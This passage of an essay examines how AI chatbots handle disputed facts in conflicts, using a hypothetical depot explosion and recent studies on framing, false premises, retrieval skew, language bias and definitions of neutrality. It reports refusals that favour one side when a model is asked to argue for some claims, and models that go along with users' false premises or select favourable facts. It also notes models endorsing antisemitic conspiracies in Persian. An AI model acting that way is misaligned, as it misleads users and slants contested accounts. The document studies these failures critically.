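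The objection is correct, but the new dispute is usually easier to settle than the old one. Anyone can compare a press office's earlier tolls with the final counts, even if nobody can establish this week how many people died at the depot. People can also agree on how to judge a record before they know which side it will help. And opposing sources sometimes agree, as Israeli and Palestinian figures roughly do on Gaza's total death toll, so a reader doesn't have to choose between them. This reply is weaker when a conflict is too new for anyone to have a record, or when the people who judge reliability all lean the same way.

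The word "prominence" is a bigger problem for a language model. If thirty careful newspapers quote the ministry's figure and one sends a correspondent to the hospital, the ministry's figure is far more prominent in reliable sources. A model that borrowed the rule would need to count a claim's separate origins rather than the pages that repeat it.

### Four states of evidence

A model can avoid both false balance and false certainty only if it judges how strong the evidence is before it decides how to answer. The evidence can be in one of four states, and each calls for a different answer.

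| State | Depot example | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Investigators publish 31 names, and neither side can find a mistake in the list | Give 31 as a fact and mention the official figures only as claims that proved wrong |
| Leaning | Two hospital clerks with separate lists both count 31 | Give 31 as the most likely toll, with the reason and what could change it |
| Open | Only the two press offices have spoken | Attribute both accounts and explain what evidence would help |
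| Unknowable for now | The army has cleared the site and sealed the hospital's records | Explain that outsiders can't establish the toll at present, and why |

People easily confuse open questions with unknowable ones because the probabilities can be the same, but the two call for different advice to the reader. If a question is open, it makes sense to check again later. If the evidence is out of reach, the reader should be suspicious of a confident new figure unless its source explains how it got access. A model can also be falsely certain that nobody can know something, for example by calling a death toll unknowable when a reporter is already collecting the names.

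Some claims about an event can be more certain than others. On the first morning, both sides say the depot exploded, so that is settled. The cause is still open. The evidence already suggests that the government's toll of 60 is too high, because it has overstated most earlier tolls.

### Three answers about the depot

Suppose a user asks what happened at the depot before the clerk has spoken to anyone. A falsely balanced answer might read:

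> The government says a rebel drone killed 60 civilians, and the rebels say a hidden munitions store blew up and killed 12 soldiers. The two accounts are equally credible, and which one you believe depends on your perspective.

The answer is less wrong now than it would be in a month, because the chance that a drone was involved is currently close to one half. But it treats 60 as a likely toll despite the government's record. It also offers only two complete stories, although other causes are possible. Its last clause is the worst part, because the cause of an explosion doesn't depend on anyone's perspective.

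A falsely certain answer could be shorter:

> A rebel drone struck a fuel depot last night, killing 60 civilians, according to multiple news reports. The rebels have denied responsibility.

If forty websites copy one government announcement, calling them "multiple news reports" is literally true, but it makes a single interested source look like many independent ones. Adding the rebels' denial afterward doesn't correct the first sentence, which has already stated the government's version as fact.

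A proportionate answer keeps what both sides accept apart from what they dispute:

A fuel depot exploded last night, and both sides say people died. The government blames a rebel drone and reports 60 civilian deaths. The rebels blame a hidden munitions store and report 12 dead soldiers. Neither has published evidence, and both could be wrong about the cause. In most earlier explosions, the government's toll was about double the final count, and rebel statements have often proved false, so neither figure is a good estimate. Names of the dead or photographs of debris would help settle the dispute.

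This answer treats the sides differently at some points because their records differ. It is about twice as long as the falsely balanced answer and four times as long as the falsely certain one. A user who wants one sentence could be told that no independent source has confirmed the cause or the toll, and that 60 is probably too high.

### Clear, absent, vague and contradictory evidence

The election experiment by Peters and colleagues tests whether three models adjust their certainty to the evidence when they report a party's position. The researchers based what they counted as correct behaviour on the passages they had supplied.

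| Evidence | What the model received | Correct behaviour | Average score (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A passage stating the party's position | Give the position without hedging | 97% |
| Absent | No passage | Say that evidence is missing and don't answer from memory | 86% |
| Vague | A passage that discusses the issue but hides the position | Hedge and explain what the passage leaves out | 85% |
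| Contradictory | Two passages giving the same party opposite positions | Report both and point out the conflict | 80% |

The scores average faithfulness, impartiality and calibration (whether the stated certainty fits the evidence), so 80% doesn't mean that four answers in five were right. Models scored about 98% on impartiality overall. If they did equally well on it with contradictory passages, the other two scores must have averaged only about 71%.

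For two newer parties, the German BSW and the Dutch BBB, the models typically merged contradictory passages into a single position that neither passage contained. This is a form of false certainty, even though the merged position looks moderate. The equivalent in the depot case would be reporting 36 deaths because that is halfway between 12 and 60.

GPT and Qwen often followed the first of two contradictory passages in the German test, but the reason is unclear. That passage usually gave the party's real position, so the cause may have been the order of the passages or what the models had learned in training.

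To test how much models rely on what they know about a party, the researchers replaced its name with a label such as "Party A". The name doesn't change what a passage means, so a different answer would suggest that the model had used outside knowledge. When the evidence was clear, the main effect was that GPT toned down German parties' language less, and the far-right AfD benefited most. When the evidence was vague, most parties' scores for faithfulness and calibration rose slightly, which suggests that the models had been filling gaps from memory when they saw the names. But GPT and Qwen did clearly worse on the BSW without its name, which doesn't fit that explanation. The BSW results may not mean much, because they cover only 17 of the 38 German issues.

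Peters and colleagues didn't test anonymous labels with contradictory evidence, which could have helped explain the preference for the first passage. Using the same test on the depot would also require care, because replacing "the government" with "Party A" removes the government's record along with any prejudice against it. The tester would have to supply that record separately.

In another condition, the researchers gave the models a passage that clearly stated the opposite of the party's real position. Scores stayed within one point of the ordinary result because the correct behaviour was to repeat the passage. This behaviour is reasonable when the task is to report what a document contains, but a chatbot that treated the ministry's announcement the same way would repeat the figure of 60 without any caveat.

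### Measuring whether an answer admits a conflict

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose an automatic measure of how an answer handles disagreement among its sources. A language model splits the answer into small claims and labels every retrieved document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One version of the score is the share of claims in conflict. The other averages this ratio over all the claims:

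conflict ratio = contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it, so an answer can lower its score by mentioning both sides in one qualified claim.

The researchers had three models write short reports on 100 topics from documents that disagreed. With a plain prompt, between 51% and 54% of the claims were in conflict. Asking the models to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered this by only 1 to 2 percentage points. A longer list of rules did no better, and for Qwen3-32B it raised the share from 54% to 56%. Part of the reason may be that the scoring can count two conflicting claims when a report gives each side's view in a separate sentence, even if the report as a whole is balanced.

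Feedback worked better than instructions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, four models answered from search results, then answered again after receiving a list of the conflicts in their evidence. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining the most. On questions with detected conflicts, it corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. In one case where a right answer became wrong, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It changed its answer because several documents that looked authoritative contradicted it.

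The chewing gum error points to a flaw in the measure, which counts all documents equally. Suppose a search about the depot returns nine copies of the government's figure and one page with the clerk's. The claim that 60 people died gets a ratio of 0.1, and the claim that 31 died gets 0.9. The claim that reports range from 31 to 60 gets 0, which is fair at that stage. If investigators then publish their list of 31 names, the correct toll has two supporting documents and nine against it, for a ratio of 0.82, while the vague range still gets 0. Training a model to minimise this ratio would therefore teach it false balance.

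Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting documents by how trustworthy they are. In a quick trial, one model's accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19% when a model rated the documents beforehand, a gain too small to show whether the idea works.

### Balancing what a model reads

An answer can be one-sided even when every document behind it is accurate. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how to protect chatbots when the collection they search contains too many documents from one side. They used 210 policy questions with no generally accepted answer. Another model labelled each reply as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the researchers averaged these labels to get a stance score.

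Their defence has two parts. A small classifier sorts the retrieved documents by stance, and the system passes two in favour, two against and one neutral to the model. The system also adds a warning that the documents may be unbalanced and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly. The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's stance scores with the most heavily skewed collections.

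| Defence | Collection skewed in favour | Collection skewed against |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Instruction only | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Quota only | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Both | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The quota accounted for most of the defence's effect, which makes sense because an instruction can't supply arguments the model never received. With an unskewed collection, the full defence raised coverage of arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 on a five-point scale and left accuracy about the same.

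The instruction to weigh both sides even-handedly wouldn't necessarily produce false balance, because a judge can weigh two cases by the same standard and find one much stronger. The instruction also asks for a balanced answer only "if the question is genuinely contested". However, the rest of the prompt undermines this condition by introducing every question as contested. It also forbids the model to say that the documents are insufficient, which rules out the right answer to an open question of fact.

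The quota is more dangerous because it applies to every question. If a user asked whether humans are warming the climate, the system would look for two documents that deny it, searching as far as the fiftieth result if necessary. The model would then read much the same mix of views that balanced newspaper articles presented in the 1990s. Yang and colleagues didn't test questions with known answers, so they haven't shown that the quota does harm there. But their results suggest it would, since the quota moved answers toward the middle even without the instruction.

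A safer design would apply the quota only to value disputes and open factual questions. For any factual question, the system could still search deliberately for contrary evidence, then discard sources that repeat others and check what remains. It would have to recognise whether a question concerns values, open facts or settled facts, and a mistake would bring back either false balance or false certainty.

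## Taking over one side's framing

An answer can get every fact right and still argue for a side. Suppose investigators eventually establish that a rebel drone hit the depot, that the army had hidden shells there, and that 19 civilians and 12 soldiers died. Suppose also that, a week earlier, the rebels had promised to spare civilian sites and the army had bombarded a rebel-held village. Two chatbots could then give these accounts:

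> A rebel drone killed 19 civilians at a fuel depot on Tuesday night. A week earlier, the rebels had promised to spare civilian sites. They claim that the army was keeping shells there.

> Shells that the army had hidden in a border town exploded on Tuesday night, killing 12 soldiers. A week earlier, the army had bombarded a rebel-held village. A drone was involved, and 19 civilians also died.

A fact-checker would find no false statement in either account, but the first would lead most readers to blame the rebels and the second would lead them to blame the army.

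### How true sentences take a side

The most obvious way to take over one side's framing is to use its nouns. "Terrorists hit the depot" and "freedom fighters hit the depot" describe the same event but imply opposite judgments of the attackers. The choice of noun can also be subtler. To test language models, Chupilkin (2026) wrote matched pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine for *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement refers to Russia's "military intervention" and the pro-Ukrainian one to "Russian occupation".

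Grammar can hide who did the harm. "Nine people were killed in the village" leaves out the killers, whom "the army shelled the village and killed nine people" would identify. Active sentences such as "nine people died" can leave them out too, though the passive voice usually gets the blame. Leaving out the killers is correct when nobody knows who they were. It is slanted when a writer knows who did the killing on both sides but names only one of them.

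Verbs of speech can signal belief or doubt. In "the ministry said 60 people died, but the rebels claimed it was 12", the ministry sounds more trustworthy, although the sentence gives no reason to trust it. "Admitted" and "pointed out" go further and imply that the statement is true. If one side has a worse record, describing that record is more honest than hinting at it with a verb.

Labels for experts can also adopt one side's framing. "An explosives engineer says a drone caused the fire" and "a former ministry adviser says a drone caused the fire" could both describe the same person. Readers need to know about both the person's expertise and their connection to the ministry, as well as the expertise and any connections of the other side's expert.

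Clause order and conjunctions affect emphasis. "The rebels fired the drone, although the army had hidden shells there" makes the shells a side issue. "The army had hidden shells there, although the rebels fired the drone" does the same to the drone.

Context can be accurate but selective. "The rebels have struck three fuel depots this year" suggests one pattern, and "the army has hidden shells at three civilian sites this year" suggests another. Every short answer leaves things out, so a useful test is whether a missing fact would change what a reasonable reader concludes.

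Where an account of a conflict starts determines who appears to be retaliating. "Rebels attacked a checkpoint on Monday, and the army struck back on Tuesday" makes the rebels look like the aggressors. "The army shelled a village on Sunday, and the rebels struck back on Monday" reverses the roles. In a long conflict there is nearly always an earlier attack to start from.

Selective context is probably the hardest of these for a chatbot's developer to detect, because the wording can be calm. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) reports experts' ratings of how eight free chatbots described sensitive topics in 15 countries. On a five-point scale, country averages ranged from 3.75 to 4.69 for neutral wording and from 3.38 to 4.12 for balance, which covers one-sidedness and omissions. On French secularism, chatbots described the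 constitutional principle but often left out the laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021 that people argue about. On Egyptian elections, some were vague about the jailing of challengers. The experts' views of what a description should include are open to dispute, but a description of an election that omits the imprisoned candidates clearly helps the government.

### Framing in the user's question

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without stating. Linguists identify one by checking whether it remains when the sentence is negated. "The rebels regret killing civilians" and "the rebels don't regret killing civilians" both presuppose that the rebels killed civilians. "Regret" triggers this presupposition, and words such as "know", "stop" and "why" trigger others. Listeners often accept presuppositions without examining them, which linguists call accommodation. *LLMs Struggle to Reject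 False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) cites research in which presuppositions often persuaded people more than direct assertions did.

The morning after the depot explosion, a user might ask, "Why did the rebels massacre civilians?" The question presupposes that the rebels caused the deaths, that they did so deliberately, and that the dead were civilians. None of these claims has been confirmed or disproved.

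A model that lists possible motives has accepted all three assumptions. One that replies "the rebels did not massacre anyone" has taken the other side and is falsely certain. A third kind of reply opens with a paragraph about loaded language and the importance of considering multiple perspectives, which treats the user as a suspect and delays the information. A better answer would be:

> If you mean Tuesday's depot explosion, nobody has yet established that the rebels caused it. The government says a rebel drone killed 60 civilians. The rebels blame a hidden munitions store and say 12 soldiers died. If it was a drone, the target may have been the army's fuel, but there is no evidence yet of what anyone intended.

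This answer corrects the assumptions by supplying the facts, without commenting on the person asking. It also identifies the event it describes, since the user may have meant a different, better-documented killing. If investigators had found that rebels lined up 31 civilians and shot them, the right answer would simply explain what is known about why.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, explain why such corrections are socially awkward. Telling people that their question rests on a mistake threatens their "face", the positive self-image they try to maintain, so speakers in many cultures avoid open contradiction. A model that imitates human conversation may do the same. To separate ignorance from politeness, the researchers asked each model directly whether a German party held a position, then asked a loaded question that assumed the opposite.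 One loaded question was whether voters resented that the AfD, a far-right party, did not favour permanent border controls. The AfD does favour them, but a Llama model replied that there were signs of many angry voters.

Some models don't always reject false assumptions, even absurd ones. Sieker and colleagues asked about politicians doing unlikely things at rival parties' conferences, such as giving a magic show. GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 84% of its answers, while Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, did so in 2%.

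Those models are old, but reasoning models still have this problem. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) builds questions from about 13,000 claims and expresses each claim with five degrees of conviction, from a neutral query to a demand for an article proving it. With reasoning on, models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. At the strongest level, the failure rate was 37% to 70%, though the models may have been following the request for a one-sided article more than accepting the claim. The paper also examines 240 answers in which two models had supported false claims. In 43% of them, the reasoning showed the model selecting favourable facts, omitting contrary ones or misrepresenting the evidence.

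### The cost of correcting too much

Telling a model to check every assumption before it answers may lead it to reject true ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found that methods which catch more false presuppositions also tend to "correct" more true ones. The weak point was the fact-checking step, where models often rejected an assumption just because they could not prove it.

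The researchers read 100 questions that real people had asked chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13. In one of their tests, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly rejected 93.7% of false presuppositions and correctly accepted 76.3% of true ones. At those rates, a model checking one presupposition in each of 100 ordinary questions would make about 12 justified objections and 21 unjustified ones. The test used artificial questions about simple facts, so the exact figures won't carry over to politics, where false assumptions may be more common. But users would soon learn to ignore a chatbot's objections if most of them were wrong.

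A model could limit this drawback by distinguishing "this is false" from "I can't confirm this", and by raising an unconfirmed assumption only when the answer depends on it. For example, whether the rebels caused the explosion matters if a user asks about the rebels' motives, but not if the user asks how to send blankets to the survivors.

### False premises in questions about the news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of how chatbots handle recent news. From 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers collected each day's top stories from six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A model wrote 25 questions a day for each service, or 2,100 in all. Each question asked for a detail, such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and had five possible answers. Six chatbots answered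 the questions with web search on.

Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%. These results are impressive for events only hours old, but the multiple-choice format inflates the scores. Accuracy fell by about 16 points when the researchers removed the options for one day's questions.

They then altered a fact in some of the English questions and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". A model had to reject the false premise or find the true facts despite it. Four models that had scored 88% to 96% on questions without a false premise scored 19% to 70% on the altered ones.

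| Model | Flagged or corrected the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The Heritage Foundation published Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. One altered question asked what share of the plan the foundation said the White House had carried out. The BBC article gave 53% but attributed the estimate to the Center for Progressive Reform. A model that answered "53%" would have given the right number but credited it to an organisation with a very different interest in the answer.

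Flagging a false premise and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Grok often chose the right answer without flagging the false premise, while Claude often flagged it and then chose a wrong answer. Claude's behavior might be more useful in an ordinary conversation, because the user would at least learn that something was wrong with the question.

Suzgun and colleagues suggest that models take the user's version of events as true and then search for material that fits it. If so, web search would make the problem worse, because the answer would come with citations. They tested only 100 altered questions per model over four days, all in English and all designed to mislead. The fall therefore points to a weakness, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users receive bad answers.

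### Framing in the retrieved documents

A model can easily copy loaded wording from the pages it retrieves. The safest approach is to describe an event in words the evidence supports and attribute any other wording to its source, as in "the government calls it a terrorist attack".

Loaded wording can also change how a model interprets an event. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested small models on reworded reports of violence in West Africa. Wording that delegitimised one party changed the output of four general-purpose models in 10% to 37.5% of cases. It changed the output of two models specialised for African conflicts in 0% and 5% of cases. The samples were small, so the true rate for the most affected model could be from about 23% to 54%.

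When documents conflict, a model's answer may depend on the language each is written in. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models mostly gave one answer without mentioning the conflict, and that several tended to follow documents in the language of the question. A user who asked about the depot in the government's language could get the government's account even if the search had also found the rebels'.

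The opposite can happen when a search finds little in the user's language. In the BBC test, every chatbot scored lowest in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages. Models answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, according to the BBC's Hindi article, Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered 10% to 12%, relying on English sources that measured something slightly different.

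### The model's own habits

A model may also argue one side of a question more readily than the other. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied an automatic fact-checking system in which a language model writes imaginary fact-checks of a claim and the system then searches for real documents that resemble them. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to write passages supporting each of 500 claims, and then passages refuting them. The model refused at least once for 94 claims when asked to support them, and for only 2 when asked to refute them. The refused claims included "5G causes COVID-19".

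Refusing to invent evidence for that claim is sensible, and the system classified about two-thirds of the 500 claims as false, so some asymmetry was to be expected. The researchers didn't report separate refusal rates for true and false claims, which would show whether the refusals depended on the evidence or on how sensitive the topic was. Refusing because of the topic would be a serious fault in a dispute like the depot's, because a model that helped to look for evidence against the munitions-store account but not for it would favor one side before any evidence had been examined.

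In this system, the supporting and refuting passages led to quite different sets of documents. But asking for support changed only about 4% of the final verdicts from "refuted" to "supported", and asking for refutation changed hardly any.

Newer models still treat some pairs of opposing requests unequally. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write for and against positions on 14 topics. A model judge rated 14.5% of the pairs as helping one side more, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. The lean ran the same way in all 11 models, so switching to a different company's chatbot would not remove it. Two other judges flagged fewer pairs, one of them under 3%, but agreed on the topics and the direction.

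### The language of the question

A language model can give a different death toll when users ask the same question in another language. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They asked each question 50 times in each side's language. The average toll was 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

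The model also denied that a strike had happened, or described a different event, far more often in the attacker's language. It did so 50 times in Hebrew but 7 times in Arabic, and 52 times in Turkish but never in Kurdish. Some Turkish answers about Turkish airstrikes instead described Kurdish militants killing 13 Turkish captives in a cave. When the researchers asked more generally what had happened, the Arabic answers mentioned dead children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, which used "terrorist" over six times as often.

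The researchers think that the model got the tolls wrong because it confused small strikes with famous, deadlier ones, which people write about more in the victims' language. Arabic news reports of the strikes gave figures close to those in an international database, and the model's Arabic figures were well above both. This suggests that the model's tolls did not come from repeating each side's propaganda. Averaging the Hebrew and Arabic answers would therefore not have given the right toll.

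GPT-3.5 is now very old, and it answered from memory. A rerun on GPT-4 went the same way but covered only ten strikes in each conflict. Work on current models has measured opinions instead of death tolls. Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages:

balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

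On a scale from −100 to 100, the balance favoured Ukraine in every language, by 70 points in Ukrainian, 54 in Swedish, 45 in Russian, 43 in Mandarin and 27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Countries where answers in the local language were more pro-Ukrainian also tended to send Ukraine more aid for their size.

Sango's score may partly reflect poor comprehension, since a model that barely understands a statement may give it a middling rating. That can't explain the Russian or Mandarin scores, since both languages have enormous amounts of text. But many of the statements are about what was justified or legitimate, so the results don't show that current models give Russian speakers different facts.

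Amayuelas and colleagues measured where a model's "neutral" passage fell between its own arguments for and against. The prompt's language affected this position about five times as much as the choice of model did. No language consistently leaned one way, and the pattern changed from topic to topic. All the models received the same translated phrases, so the translations may have caused some of the differences between languages. The position varied far more between prompts in the same language than between languages, but those prompts also asked for different genres and aspects of a topic.

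Language can affect how readily a chatbot endorses a falsehood, as NewsGuard's Mandarin audit also suggested. In March 2026 the ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, gave four leading chatbots eight prompts about antisemitism and the Iran war in English and Persian. Pierre reports in *Silicon Valley’s Language Models Don’t Debunk Persian Language Antisemitism, Report Says* that the chatbots were far more likely to endorse antisemitic conspiracy theories in Persian than in English. Eight prompts is a small sample, but a developer who tested only in English would have missed the difference.

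### How news agencies handle disputed words

News agencies sell the same stories to customers on opposite sides of a dispute, so they have long needed rules for contested words. They usually report statements with "said", whoever is speaking. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025), a study of reporting on Israel and Gaza, includes an example that shows this convention and its limits. One sentence begins "Israeli authorities say at least 200 people are dead", and another has Palestinian authorities "say at least 232 Palestinians have died". Both use the verb "say", but the dead are "people" in the first sentence and "Palestinians" in the second.

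News organisations' common rule for disputed acts is to describe what happened and attribute the judgement. Reuters does not call a particular group or attack "terrorist" in its own voice, and the BBC prefers specific words such as "bomber" and "gunman". For disputed places, agencies choose one name and often add the other, as in "the Falkland Islands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas". They also revise their choices, as the Associated Press did in 2019 when it switched from "Kiev", which comes from Russian, to the Ukrainian "Kyiv".

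These rules suit a chatbot well, since a user can see who is making each judgement, but they don't satisfy everyone. British ministers criticised the BBC in October 2023 for not calling Hamas terrorists, because they saw the refusal as a failure to state a fact.

### Is any wording free of framing?

That criticism supports a broader objection that a model can only choose whose framing to adopt, because every description includes some features and leaves out others. The premise is true. Even "a depot exploded" favors whoever was responsible by not mentioning them. But it doesn't follow that all wordings are equally slanted.

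Both sides in the depot dispute would accept "exploded" and "people died", though each would want to add more. Only the rebels would reject "terrorist attack", and only the government would reject "the army's arms dump". On the first morning, a model can use words that neither side rejects to tell the user everything that anyone has established, and attribute the disputed terms to the side that uses them.

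Acceptance by both sides can't be the final standard, however, because either side could then veto an accurate word by objecting to it. Russia calls its war in Ukraine a "special military operation", but sending an army across a border to seize territory is an invasion by any ordinary definition. Chupilkin used "full-scale invasion" even in pro-Russian statements. If investigators prove that a rebel drone hit the depot, a model should write "drone strike" even if the rebels still object. Keeping to "explosion" at that point would favor the rebels by omitting an established fact. Calling it a "massacre" would require further evidence that the rebels meant to kill the civilians.

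## What neutrality can mean on a disputed fact

A model that writes "drone strike" after investigators have proved there was one will look biased to some of the rebels' supporters. Whether it is biased depends on which of several standards people mean by "neutrality."

Neutrality can mean symmetry, approval or accuracy. Symmetry means treating mirror-image requests alike, so a model that writes a strong speech for a tax cut also writes an equally strong one against it. Approval means giving the answer that is most acceptable to people on opposing sides. Accuracy means following the evidence, whichever side that helps. Evidence alone can't settle whether a tax cut is fair, so on questions of value the choice is mainly between symmetry and approval, which tend to favour similar answers. On questions of fact, accuracy matters too and can conflict with both.

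### Two accusers with different records

Suppose that a week after the depot explosion, shells land on two villages. The government accuses the rebels of shelling one, and the rebels accuse the army of shelling the other. The government, which has radar that tracks shells, makes such accusations 90% of the time when they would be true and 10% of the time when they would be false. The rebels make them 90% and 60% of the time. The likelihood ratios are 9 and 1.5, so if each accusation starts at a probability of 0.5, the government's rises to 0.90 and the rebels' to 0.60.

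A model could describe both accusations in the same words, saying that one side accuses the other and nobody has confirmed it. This would be false balance, because 0.90 and 0.60 call for different answers. A model could instead judge both sides' records by the same method, which doesn't conflict with accuracy.

Now suppose that each side's supporters rated three possible answers from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Government supporters | Rebel supporters |
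|---|---|---|
| The government's accusation is very likely true, and the rebels' is uncertain | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Each side accuses the other, and nobody has confirmed either claim | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| The rebels' accusation is very likely true, and the government's is uncertain | 0.30 | 0.80 |

If supporters rate answers out of loyalty, the answer that both sides approve of most evenly does not depend on either side's record. Supporters would give much the same ratings if the two sides swapped records, so the same answer would be chosen whatever the evidence.

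### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray and colleagues turned approval into a formal definition in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They give each possible answer two scores, s₁ and s₂, for the average approval from each side. They then discard any answer that another one beats on one side without doing worse on the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

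maximum equal approval = the answer on the frontier with the lowest |s₁ − s₂|

Without the frontier requirement, a useless answer that both sides disliked equally would count as neutral. An answer on the frontier can gain approval from one side only by losing some from the other. If the possible answers form a continuous range, with some favouring each side, the frontier crosses the line of equal approval exactly once. All three answers in the village example are on the frontier, and their gaps are 0.40, 0.02 and 0.50.

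The researchers want such answers for a practical reason. They argue that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides, and that one information source everyone trusts is better than several that each serve one side.

The study tested the idea on 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, it used ten Reddit questions that ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Five models answered every question in their default manner. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. On the approval scale, 0.5 means neutral and 0.75 means "agree" that the answer deserves approval.

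| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

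The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average, and every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. Default answers from GPT, Llama, Gemini and Claude scored higher with liberals overall, though on school vouchers most defaults scored higher with conservatives. Grok's defaults leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others, and these leanings roughly cancelled out. Its approval was even between the two sides but fairly low, so it was rarely on the frontier.

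Answers that took a participant's own side scored about 0.75 for approval, and balanced answers scored less than 10% lower on average. The drop was much larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26%, which the researchers attribute to disapproval of including the other side at all.

These results are encouraging for questions of value, although even the balanced answers scored slightly below "agree". Approval was also lower for politically charged questions, and "Who is to blame for the depot?" would be one.

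### What approval could add on a question of fact

Stray and colleagues deliberately limited the study to values, so they would ask whether people favour carbon taxes but not whether the climate is changing. They suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources and interpretations to trust. That is probably true of the dispute over the depot, but people can check the sources' records, as they can under Wikipedia's due-weight rule.

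The researchers suggest that approval could favour the truth. People should object to misleading arguments from the other side, so an answer that contains them should lose approval. The researchers leave this for future research, and their own results give some reason to doubt it. Participants' ratings of whether an answer was fair, unbiased and worthy of approval rose and fell together. In earlier news studies that the researchers cite, readers' judgements of accuracy, fairness and completeness also behaved like a single opinion. If readers who dislike an answer also tend to call it inaccurate, asking about accuracy instead of approval won't help much.

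Ratings are also open to abuse. If the rebels' supporters learned that low scores change the answer, they could give zero to every answer that mentions drone debris.

The case for using approval is stronger once the evidence has narrowed the choice. A developer could keep only the answers that state the facts with the right degree of certainty, then pick the one with the highest and most even approval. Suppose investigators have proved that a rebel drone hit the depot and that the army had hidden shells there. An answer that mentions only the strike would be true, but one that also mentions the shells would probably annoy fewer rebel supporters without hiding anything from anyone else.

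Low approval from one side can also give a developer a reason to check for a missing fact or a loaded word, though sometimes there is nothing to correct.

### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no answer to a political question is fully neutral, because a moderate position is still a position, neutrality relies on values such as tolerance, and silence tends to help the stronger side. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because an answer's effects are uncertain and outsiders can't see its maker's intentions. Training text and human raters also have biases, and because a model's output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

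The lack of a neutral midpoint matters less for facts. Nobody needs the midpoint between 60 deaths and 12. If 31 people died, 31 is the right answer for both sides, even if it helps one of them. Silence may be a bigger problem for facts, because a chatbot that declines to discuss the depot leaves the user with forty websites that report 60. Biased training text is as much of a problem for a model that aims at accuracy as for one that aims at balance.

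Preferring accuracy is a value judgement, but both press offices appeal to that value whenever they insist that their figure is true.

Fisher and colleagues think developers should still try for neutrality. They adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. The last column of the table below applies each one to a user's question about how many people died at the depot, asked after investigators have published 31 names.

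| Approximation | Meaning | Likely result for the depot toll |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | The user is left with the government's 60 |
| Avoidance | Give related information instead | The user learns what fuel depots are for |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present all reasonable views | False balance, if 60 and 12 still count as reasonable |
| Output transparency | Label a biased answer as biased | A warning next to "60" doesn't correct it |
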